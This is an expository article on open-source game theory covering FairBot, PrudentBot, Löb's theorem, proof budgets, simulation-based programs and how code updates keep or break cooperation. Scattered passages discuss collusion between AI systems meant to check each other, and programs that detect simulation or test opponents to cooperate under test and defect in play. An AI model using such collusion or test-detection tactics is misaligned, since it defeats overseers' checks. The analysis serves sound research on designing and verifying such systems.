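Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information programs need about one another before they cooperate. Their library has eight programs. Four are FairBot, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The other four choose by simulating how their opponent plays against certain fixed programs.

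The experimenters used replicator dynamics to see which programs would prevail. In this standard model of evolution, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

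The experimenters then made the programs uncertain about which opponent they faced. Each belief gave the most probability to the program actually submitted and less to programs further from it. One set of beliefs used behavioural distance, the number of the eight opponents that two programs treat differently. The other used textual distance, the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. The transparency level is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The experimenters raised it in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution.

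Full cooperation appeared abruptly. With behaviour-based beliefs and a caution level of 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every one reached full cooperation at 0.48. The lowest transparency that allowed full cooperation was:

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
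| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information, and behaviour is the better guide only at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9. A caution level of 1 requires full transparency because any blurred belief assigns some probability to the unconditional defector. With less transparency than their caution level required, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where behaviour-based beliefs kept them cycling with about 20% mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about collusion between AI systems meant to check each other, so for them the thresholds suggest how much a designer should conceal.

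The figures also depend on an assumed answer to an open question about the lengths of certain proofs. That answer determines how FairBot fares against two of the other programs. If the opposite answer is correct, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

Even the behaviour-based distance is a poor guide to how an updated program would treat a particular counterpart. In the published table of outcomes, FairBot's choices differ from TitForTatBot's against two of the eight opponents, and from OBot's against two as well. The measured change would therefore be the same if Bob replaced his FairBot with either program. But TitForTatBot would keep cooperating with Ann's FairBot, whereas OBot would defect against it and end the cooperation.

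The experiments also leave out the Heron case, in which a hostile update keeps the family name. At every transparency level above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so the counterpart always has some sign of a program change to react to. The hostile Heron update gives Ann's program no such sign. Making her program more cautious doesn't help, because it would have to treat the faithful Heron and the hostile one alike.

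## Can a program accept any update that it can prove cooperative?

The hostile Heron update succeeds because Ann's program checks only its counterpart's name. A program that can read all of Bob's new code could try to predict its behavior. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can do this correctly for every program. But FairBot doesn't need such a procedure, because it defects whenever it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate.

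### FairBot

Written out, FairBot's rule is:

```
FairBot(other program):
    if I find a proof that other program cooperates with me:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

FairBot looks for proofs in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check line by line. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode text, PA can also express statements about programs and proofs, such as "Bob's program cooperates with Ann's" or "this statement has a proof in PA". In the simplest version of the theory, FairBot can search proofs of any length. No real program could do that, because an unsuccessful search would never end, but this assumption makes the logic much easier to follow.

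FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates with Bob's program, it has found a proof that Bob's program cooperates, so Bob's program does cooperate. This argument covers every program Bob could write, so Ann doesn't have to approve his releases one by one.

FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it looks as if both will fail to find one and defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason. Vladimir Slepnev proved that the two programs cooperate in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

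### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem concerns the statement □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ is true":

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

This is surprising because □φ → φ looks harmless for any φ. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

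The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods supply a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The following reasoning then goes through in PA:

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does "if ψ has a proof, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, then "ψ has a proof" has one too, since PA can check the original proof step by step.
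3. Together, these mean that if ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof.
4. By the assumption, φ is then true. So if ψ has a proof, then φ.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
6. Since ψ has a proof, step 4 yields φ.

Now take two FairBots, Ann's and Bob's, whose texts may differ. Let A be "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves each of these lines:

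```
1.  □A → B   and   □B → A
2.  (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3.  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4.  □(A and B) → (A and B)
5.  A and B
```

Line 1 restates how FairBot works. If A has a proof, Bob's FairBot finds it and cooperates, and if B has a proof, Ann's FairBot does the same. Line 2 combines the two halves. Line 3 holds because a proof of two statements together also gives a proof of each. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA also proves line 5, and both programs cooperate.

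### Rewrites, translations and new proof systems

The proof uses nothing about the two programs except line 1. Bob can therefore add a comment, rename his variables, reverse his if-clause or translate the whole program from Python into C++ without Ann having to change anything. PA only has to be able to prove that the new code still cooperates whenever a proof of Ann's cooperation exists.

Barasz and colleagues prove a more general result about *modal agents*. These are programs, such as FairBot, whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how a counterpart acts toward them and toward a fixed set of simpler programs. If PA can prove that two programs act alike against every counterpart, then every modal agent treats both alike. An update that replaces one with the other therefore can't disturb cooperation with any modal agent.

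Bob may also change the formal system in which his FairBot looks for proofs. Barasz and colleagues show that cooperation survives if there is some system S for which Löb's theorem holds, both programs' own systems prove everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do. Any proof of cooperation in S then gives both FairBots the proofs they need. Since S can prove this too, the five lines above work with S in place of PA.

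Even two systems that contradict each other can meet the condition. One FairBot might use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two FairBots still cooperate, with plain PA as S.

But the false axiom does make a FairBot exploitable. Suppose Ann adopts it in an update, and Bob submits a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. PA contains no contradiction, so Bob's program defects. But Ann's new axiom implies that the search will succeed, so her FairBot proves the false statement that Bob's program cooperates. Her FairBot therefore cooperates, and she gets 0. Barasz and colleagues don't discuss this attack, but it follows from their definitions. Ann would get no warning from her existing counterparts, since ordinary FairBots would still cooperate with her.

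### An upgrade that PrudentBot rejects

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. They prove that a modal agent can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the counterpart treats it. PrudentBot therefore also considers how the counterpart treats DefectBot, a program that always defects:

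```
PrudentBot(other program):
    if PA proves that other program cooperates with me
       and PA+1 proves that other program defects against DefectBot:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Call these conditions the cooperation test and the DefectBot test. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each system proves the consistency of those below it, but not its own. (The same limit causes trouble for an agent that tries to vouch for its own successor.)

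The DefectBot test needs the stronger system because FairBot would fail it in PA. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. So FairBot passes the test, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate.

Suppose Bob upgrades his FairBot from PA to PA+1. The new version can find every proof that the old one could, and more. An ordinary FairBot still cooperates with it, because PA still serves as the common system, but PrudentBot does not. By the same reasoning as before, "the new version defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA+1 is consistent". PrudentBot looks for a proof of this in PA+1, but PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects. Bob's new version then can't find a proof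 that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too. Both payoffs fall from 3 to 1, even though the new version does defect against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires.

Ann can repair this by having her PrudentBot run its DefectBot test in PA+2, which has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom. Bob's new version then passes the test, and PA can verify this by checking the proof. The two programs are now in the same position as two FairBots. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

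After the repair, Ann's new PrudentBot can cooperate with older versions too. Its cooperation test still uses PA, so proving that it defects against DefectBot requires only the consistency of PA, and an old PrudentBot can do this in PA+1. If she instead moved both tests up a step, the proof would require the consistency of PA+1, and her old and new PrudentBots would defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues remark that using a much higher system in the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. The cooperation test alone protects it from exploitation. If Ann sets the DefectBot test at PA+100, her program can accept FairBots that use any system from PA to PA+99, which leaves Bob plenty of room for upgrades. With the test at PA+1, PrudentBot earns 1 point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 points less against each FairBot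 that has moved to PA+1. It then does better than FairBot only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as these upgraded FairBots.

### A proof that a proof exists

PrudentBot can also reject an update that doesn't change the formal system. The opening post of *Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 online discussion, asks whether FairBot is essentially the only modal agent that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and considers only how its counterpart treats it. A commenter replies with a counterexample, here called the double-box agent. FairBot needs a proof of Q, "the other program cooperates with me", while the double-box agent needs a proof that Q has a proof, so its condition is □□Q instead of □Q. Bob might make this change so that his program could accept a short argument that a proof exists, without writing out the proof.

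In practice, each condition holds exactly when the other does. If Q has a proof, PA can prove that it does, and because PA is sound, it proves that Q has a proof only when Q has one. The double-box agent is therefore unexploitable. It also cooperates with its own copies. Let P be "the double-box agent cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof, then PA proves that it has one, which is enough for the agent to cooperate. So PA proves □P → P, and P follows by Löb's theorem. A similar argument shows that the agent cooperates with FairBot.

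PrudentBot still defects against it. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so the double-box agent would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved its own inconsistency. PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, would then be inconsistent. To show that the double-box agent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot would therefore again have to prove the consistency of PA+1 within PA+1. Moving the DefectBot test to PA+2 fixes this case too.

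### A self-check that breaks cooperation with FairBot

FairBot itself can fail to recognise a harmless change. Suppose Bob updates his FairBot to also search for a contradiction in PA and defect if it finds one. PA has none, so this precaution never triggers. But to prove that the new version cooperates, PA would have to prove that the search fails, and therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Ann's FairBot therefore finds no proof that Bob's will cooperate, and defects.

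Bob's new version is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. Member number *K* cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the counterpart cooperates. Bob's version is number 0, and PA+0 is PA itself. Ann could accept Bob's version by moving her FairBot to PA+1, but Bob could then move to a higher *K*. Barasz and colleagues state, with only an outline of the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also defects against every WaitFairBot above some *K*. So whatever system Ann chooses, there will be some update of this kind that her FairBot cannot prove cooperative.

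The table shows what happens when an updated program meets the old versions of FairBot and PrudentBot. Most entries come from applying published definitions to updates and are not themselves published results.

| Update | With the old FairBot | With the old PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, translated into another language | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot, moved from PA to PA+1 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
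| FairBot, changed to the double-box agent | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| FairBot, with a check that PA is consistent | Both defect | Both defect |
| PrudentBot, DefectBot test moved to PA+2 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot, both tests moved up one step | Both cooperate | Both defect |

### Proof budgets

A real FairBot can't search for a proof forever, so it has a proof budget, which is the length in characters of the longest proof it will consider. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). They point out that 10 characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample.

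Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited budgets. Let p(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with budget *k* cooperate". Suppose the formal system can prove, for all *k* at once, that p(*k*) is true if p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the system can prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. This condition holds for FairBot, so two copies with a large enough budget cooperate.

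A proof about a search through *k* characters can itself fit into *k* characters because it doesn't carry out the search. It covers all budgets at once, which takes a fixed number of characters, and then applies the result to one particular *k*. The only part that grows with *k* is the space needed to write *k* down, and even a trillion takes only 40 binary digits.

Updates create another difficulty because they can make a program longer, and a proof about a longer program is usually longer. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify Bob's program. Suppose Ann's FairBot has a fixed proof budget of a million characters and refers to Bob's program by quoting its code. If his next release is more than a million characters long, no proof about it can fit within the budget, and her program defects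 regardless of what his would have done. Comments also use up some of the budget, though only an extraordinarily long one would make a difference.

Critch's solution is to let the budget grow with the counterpart's code. A program with budget parameter *k* is *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of the other program's cooperation no longer than

*k* + G(length of the other program's code)

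where G is an increasing function. Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both of their budget parameters are above some threshold. The parameters can differ, and so can the programs' texts.

How fast G must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that a given proof exists. Critch expects this length to be roughly proportional to the length of the given proof in a well-designed system. By his formula, an allowance of slightly more than six times the square of the code's length would then be enough. That is about 6 million characters for a 1,000-character program, and about 24 million if an update doubles the program's length.

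This doesn't guarantee that Ann's program will accept every G-fair update. The threshold in Critch's theorem depends on the two programs, so it may rise when Bob rewrites his, and Ann's old *k* may then be too small. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine asks, as an open problem, how large the budget has to be for a specific pair of programs and whether it grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions. Until someone answers that, Ann can only choose a large *k* and hope that it is enough for Bob's later versions.

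### When Bob raises his budget

Among G-fair programs, Bob can raise his budget as far as he likes. PrudentBot's requirements are harder to meet, because its DefectBot test often requires proving that another program's proof search fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot only because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and doesn't find one.

Duclaux and colleagues show that proving such a failure can take more characters than the search covered. Suppose that whenever a program's search of budget *k* failed, the resulting action had a proof of at most *k* characters. Consider AntiBot, a program that plays against a copy of itself. It searches, with budget *k*, for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which soundness rules out. So the search fails and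 AntiBot defects. By assumption, that defection has a proof of at most *k* characters, but then the search would have found it, so the assumption must be false.

How much longer a proof of failure must be is an open question, and Duclaux and colleagues assumed an answer to it in their transparency experiments. The question comes down to how many symbols the system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for each *n*, if only by checking every case. The length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, possibly a very small one, but nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough.

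Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that gives both of its tests the same budget *k*. Whether it cooperates with a FairBot of budget *k*, or even with its own copies, depends on the answer to the open question. In the unbounded theory, PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1, but with budgets the only remedy is a larger budget for the DefectBot test.

Raising FairBot's budget therefore has much the same effect as moving it from PA to PA+1. Suppose Ann's PrudentBot has just enough budget to prove that Bob's FairBot will fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Bob then buys faster computers and multiplies his FairBot's budget by a thousand. His program still defects against DefectBot, but the proof that its search fails may no longer fit into Ann's budget. If he keeps raising his budget while hers stays fixed, that proof eventually won't fit, because the length of the shortest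 one grows without limit. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider updates, but this result follows from the growth rate above.

### What computers have checked

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues stated that their program DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everything. They checked their results in Lean 4, a proof language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step.

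Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library has to inspect only ten definitions. The checked results include proofs that FairBot can't be exploited at any budget and that two FairBots cooperate when they have the same, sufficiently large budget. The twelve programs in their main table form 78 pairings, counting each program's pairing with itself. They settled 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the open question about proof length.

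More than half of the code establishes a limit that earlier work had assumed, on how long a proof must be to show that another given proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues could show only that this length grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the given proof's length. That is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem, but in Critch's formula for G it would mean that doubling the length of Bob's code multiplies the required allowance by more than 65,000. This is only an upper limit, so the true length may be far lower.

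Two other Lean projects are related. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with no budget for proof search. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a library of nine programs with hand-written proofs of how each pair plays. Its AI pipeline turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into checked proofs of the outcomes, and on its own it reproved 40 of the library's 45 results. A developer could use a tool like this before a release to check whether the new version still cooperates with the counterparts that matter. The outcome tables of Duclaux and colleagues are less directly useful for this because both programs in them have the same budget, and versions released at different times may well have different ones.

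### Cooperators that FairBot turns away

As long as the formal system is sound, no update, however hostile, can exploit FairBot. But FairBot gives up cooperation with faithful updates that are hard to prove anything about. If Bob's new version is a FairBot that Ann's fails to recognise, both defect and each loses 2 points. If his new version cooperates while Ann's defects, Bob gets 0 and Ann gets 4.

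Duclaux and colleagues proved that this second outcome occurs in a case that could easily arise from an update. Suppose Bob decides his FairBot is too suspicious and reverses its default, so that the new version cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Ann still has the old version, with the same budget. Whatever that budget is, Bob's program cooperates and Ann's defects.

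The proof relies on symmetry. Bob's new program is Ann's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. Exchanging the two words in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so whenever one program's search succeeds, the other's does too. So the two programs always take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so Ann's program must be the one that defects.

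A ban list can have the same result. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' library cooperates with everyone except one named program, which it detects by searching for a proof that its counterpart's text is identical to that program's. The search fails against FairBot, so the program cooperates. But FairBot needs a proof that the search fails, and whether one fits into its budget is again the open question. If none fits, FairBot defects. Bob could avoid the problem by having his program compare the texts directly, which would make its behaviour much easier to prove.

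FairBot therefore gives Bob a reason to write code that others can reason about, which Critch and colleagues count among the attractions of such programs. He could also publish a proof of cooperation with each release. In their design, FairBot goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker, but Ann's program could try Bob's proof first. If the proof is valid and within her program's search limit, the program reaches the same answer far sooner than it would by searching. A bogus proof would fail the check. Duclaux and colleagues call the unaided search computationally impractical, and they worked out how their programs behave by proving theorems about them rather than running them.

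Levine suggests that a program facing unfamiliar code may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Logical induction could provide this by assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as more proofs come in. Ann's program could then cooperate with a new version that seemed 95% likely to cooperate back. It would accept more of the faithful updates, but it would lose FairBot's guarantee, and Bob could design hostile updates to look trustworthy. Ann's program could instead run the new version and copy its action, which requires no proofs, but two programs that each run the other need some way to stop.

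## Can running the new version replace reasoning about it?

Ann's program can find out what Bob's new version will do by running it. Ann's program passes its own source code to Bob's program as input, waits for Bob's program to choose an action, and then takes the same action. This works if Bob's program decides without running anyone else's. But if Bob's program follows the same rule, Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, which runs Bob's again. Each run has to wait for the one inside it, so neither program ever chooses an action.

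### Ending the loop

Oesterheld ended the loop by giving the program a small chance, ε, of cooperating without looking:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(other program):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        run other program on my own text
        return the action it chose
```

Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs each cooperate immediately with probability ε and otherwise run the other program. The chain has exactly *n* nested runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The average number of nested runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and 9 when ε is 0.10.

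The chain can end only when some run cooperates without running the other program, so the innermost run always cooperates. The run around it copies that action, and so does every run further out. Ann's and Bob's programs therefore always cooperate. The size of ε affects only how long they take.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, though the programs play the game only once.

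### What a defector gains

Let *c* be the probability that Bob's program cooperates with Ann's. Her program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. Under the standard payoffs, Bob gets 3 if Ann's program cooperates, plus 1 if his own defects, so on average he gets

3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*

If ε is below 2/3, Bob's expected payoff rises with *c*, so he does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 3. If ε is above 2/3, Ann's program checks Bob's less than a third of the time. Cooperating always lowers his payoff by 1 but raises it by 3 only when her program checks, so he does better by defecting. This is why Oesterheld sets the limit for ε at 2/3 with these payoffs.

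Unlike FairBot, the program can be exploited slightly. If Bob's update always defects, Ann's program still cooperates with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, Bob averages 1.03 and Ann 0.99, whereas each would get 1 from mutual defection. Oesterheld told Filan that tit for tat has the same weakness, since it loses the first round to a defector.

Ann's program responds equally mildly to a partial defector. If Bob's new version cooperates 95% of the time, Ann's program defects just under 5% of the time, and both players average about 2.90. In the interview, Oesterheld said it was unclear how harshly a program should treat a partial defector.

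All of this assumes that Bob's program behaves the same when Ann's program runs it as it does in the game. Its input, Ann's text, is the same both times, so it can't use that to tell the two runs apart. But if it can also read the clock or the machine's name, it might detect that it is running on Ann's computer, cooperate there and defect in the game. Ann would then get 0 and Bob 4. To prevent this, Ann's program needs to run Bob's in an environment that hides such information.

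### Which updates make no difference

ε-grounded FairBot uses nothing but the action that Bob's program returns. Bob can therefore rewrite his code in any way, or even replace it with a neural network. As long as Ann's machine can run the result and it treats her program as before, nothing changes. Cooper and colleagues point out this property in their own simulation-based programs: if one player's program always takes a certain action in equilibrium, any other program that always takes it against the same opponents leaves every player's payoff unchanged.

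Ann's program also accepts some updates that FairBot turns away. One of these was a FairBot with its default reversed, so that it cooperates unless it proves that the other program defects. ε-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so the statement that it is certain to defect is false and has no proof. Bob's reversed program therefore cooperates, and Ann's copies it. (If Bob's program instead looked for a proof that hers would *probably* defect, this argument would fail.)

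Running Bob's program doesn't help if that program needs a proof it can't find. Suppose Bob's program is the FairBot that also checks whether its axioms are consistent. It cooperates only if it can prove that Ann's program is certain to cooperate. Ann's program is certain to cooperate only if Bob's does, and Bob's does only if the axioms are consistent. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, so Bob's program defects. Ann's program then defects too, unless it happens to cooperate without running Bob's.

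Oesterheld explains such cases by observing that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. Bob's self-checking FairBot defects against its copies too. CliqueBot is an exception, because it cooperates with its copies but defects against ε-grounded FairBot because their source texts differ.

### Four programs that cooperate with one another

Bob might replace his program with one that works on a different principle altogether. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that he can often do this safely. It covers FairBot, PrudentBot (the stricter FairBot that also tests how a counterpart treats an unconditional defector), ε-grounded FairBot and a program called CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues introduced CIMCIC, which is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

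```
CIMCIC(other program):
    if I find a proof that, if I cooperate,
       other program cooperates with me:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

FairBot has to prove that the other program cooperates, whereas CIMCIC has to prove only that the other program cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC is still unexploitable, because when it cooperates, the condition in that proven statement is met, so the other program cooperates too.

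To cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC needs to prove that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot will too. The proof is almost immediate, because if CIMCIC cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether or not it simulates CIMCIC. FairBot also needs Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates as well. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

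PrudentBot's test needs a small change, because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, the unconditional defector, with probability ε and so would always fail the original test. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε.

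If that condition holds and 0 < ε ≤ 2/3, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. If Ann uses one of them, Bob can switch among all four without losing her cooperation.

### A faster program that PrudentBot rejects

The condition on θ also means that changing a single number can end cooperation. Suppose Ann runs PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and Bob runs ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. Bob's program defects against DefectBot 99% of the time, so it passes Ann's test, and each player gets 3.

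Bob then decides that his program is too slow and raises ε to 0.10. Against another ε-grounded FairBot, this cuts the average number of nested runs from 99 to 9. But his program now defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time. Ann's PrudentBot can't prove that this rate is at least 95%, so it defects. Bob's program cooperates without running Ann's program 10% of the time and otherwise copies its defection. Ann's average payoff falls to 1.3 and Bob's to 0.9. Both would still get 3 if he had raised ε only to 0.05.

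FairBot and CIMCIC have no such threshold, and two ε-grounded FairBots can use different values of ε. One value can be zero, because the other program will eventually end the chain. This creates a risk that Oesterheld's note doesn't discuss. Suppose Bob's developers delete their program's ε branch, see that it still cooperates with Ann's program, and release the simpler version. Ann's developers run the same test against Bob's old version, get the same result and delete their branch too. When the two new versions interact, they run each other forever.

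### More than two players

If Ann's program faces both Bob's and Carol's, it may need to run both. With ε = 0.01, each such run leads to 1.98 more on average, so new runs start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues show that if all three programs work this way, the chance that they ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%.

Their solution is to make all the runs stop at the same point. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists with one or more numbers removed from the front. The count falls by one for each number removed, so every chain of runs ends at the same number in the list. The program can then respond to a whole history of simulated moves, whereas ε-grounded FairBot responds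 to only one. If the program also stores results to avoid repeating runs, its average running time is finite.

If such programs all receive the same list, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, provided that each player gets more than the others could limit them to. They can sustain fewer combinations if the lists are private.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates and 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, that pirate takes 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, they can prevent this, and each of the three gets 9. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

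Suppose the programs have private lists, and the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. When the other two programs run it on their own lists, each run produces a defection three quarters of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore hire lawyers at the same time only nine sixteenths of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 from cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. A shared list solves the problem because both runs then give the same result.

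Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, the pirates can't achieve full cooperation with any programs that use one another's code only by running it and don't punish one another by refusing to finish. In some games, a more elaborate design does help, such as running the counterpart twice on independent random numbers and cooperating only if both runs go well. Exactly which outcomes such designs can sustain is still an open question.

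Private lists are enough for Ann and Bob. Cooper and colleagues prove that the restriction does not apply when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. The standard payoffs have this form, since a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting.

A drawback of shared randomness is that its equilibrium strategies are less tolerant of harmless rewrites than ε-grounded FairBot is. Each program may also have private random numbers, and the strategies punish any program that reads them. If Bob's update uses a private random number to label a log entry, the other programs will punish it, even though the number doesn't affect its action.

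### Programs that recognise a test

Ann could avoid nested runs by testing Bob's program against something simpler than her own. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post, explores this idea and calls a program nice if it doesn't defect against an opponent it predicts will cooperate. Ann's program tests for niceness by running Bob's against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. If Bob's program cooperates in that test, Ann's cooperates with Bob's. An ε-grounded FairBot passes after just two nested calls.

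The post then gives a program for Bob that defeats Ann's test. Before choosing an action, Bob's program runs its opponent with no program as input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so Bob's program cooperates too. Ann's real program tries to run the missing input and crashes, so Bob's program defects. Bob's program therefore passes Ann's test as nice, but when it plays her real program, she gets 0 and he gets 4.

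Fixing this particular trick would not help, because Bob's program can read its opponent's code and can always tell a simple stand-in from Ann's program. A developer who checks each new release against sample opponents has the same problem. ε-grounded FairBot avoids it by using itself as the test opponent, but this also causes the nested runs.

The post's second attempt edits Bob's code instead of running it. Ann's program replaces every instruction that would run her program with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code can still defect. This removes the loop, but two copies of Ann's program defect against each other because neither contains such an instruction to replace.

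### When an update changes only the speed

Another weakness of the edited-code test is that it can pass a program that may defect in a real game against a cooperative opponent that takes too long to run. The post's example is BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the action, but defects if time runs out. BudgetBot passes the test because the edited code has nothing slow left to run. According to the post, the same can happen with ε-grounded FairBot.

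An update can therefore end cooperation without changing any decision the program would make if it had enough time. Suppose Ann runs BudgetBot and Bob runs ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. Each time BudgetBot runs Bob's program, the chain has a 1% chance of ending there. If each round of the chain takes a millisecond, about 1,000 rounds fit into the one-second limit, and the chance of running out of time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If Bob then releases a version that takes 10 milliseconds per round, only 100 rounds fit, and the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Both players' average payoffs drop from 3 to about 2.3.

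Bob can make up for the lost speed by raising ε, but then his program loses more to defectors and may fail PrudentBot's test. The table shows the trade-off for his slower version:

| ε | Average nested runs against its own copy | Chance that BudgetBot runs out of time | PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 | Bob's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 37% | Cooperates | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | Cooperates | 0.95 |
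| 0.10 | 9 | 0.003% | Defects | 0.90 |

Ann can't drop the time limit, because a counterpart that never finishes would keep her program from ever choosing an action. A commenter on the post suggests counting computing steps instead of seconds. Each program would start with an allowance of steps, called gas, and pass part of it to any program it runs. A slow computer then couldn't cause a defection, but an update that needs more steps still could.

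### Is running a program cheaper than proving something about it?

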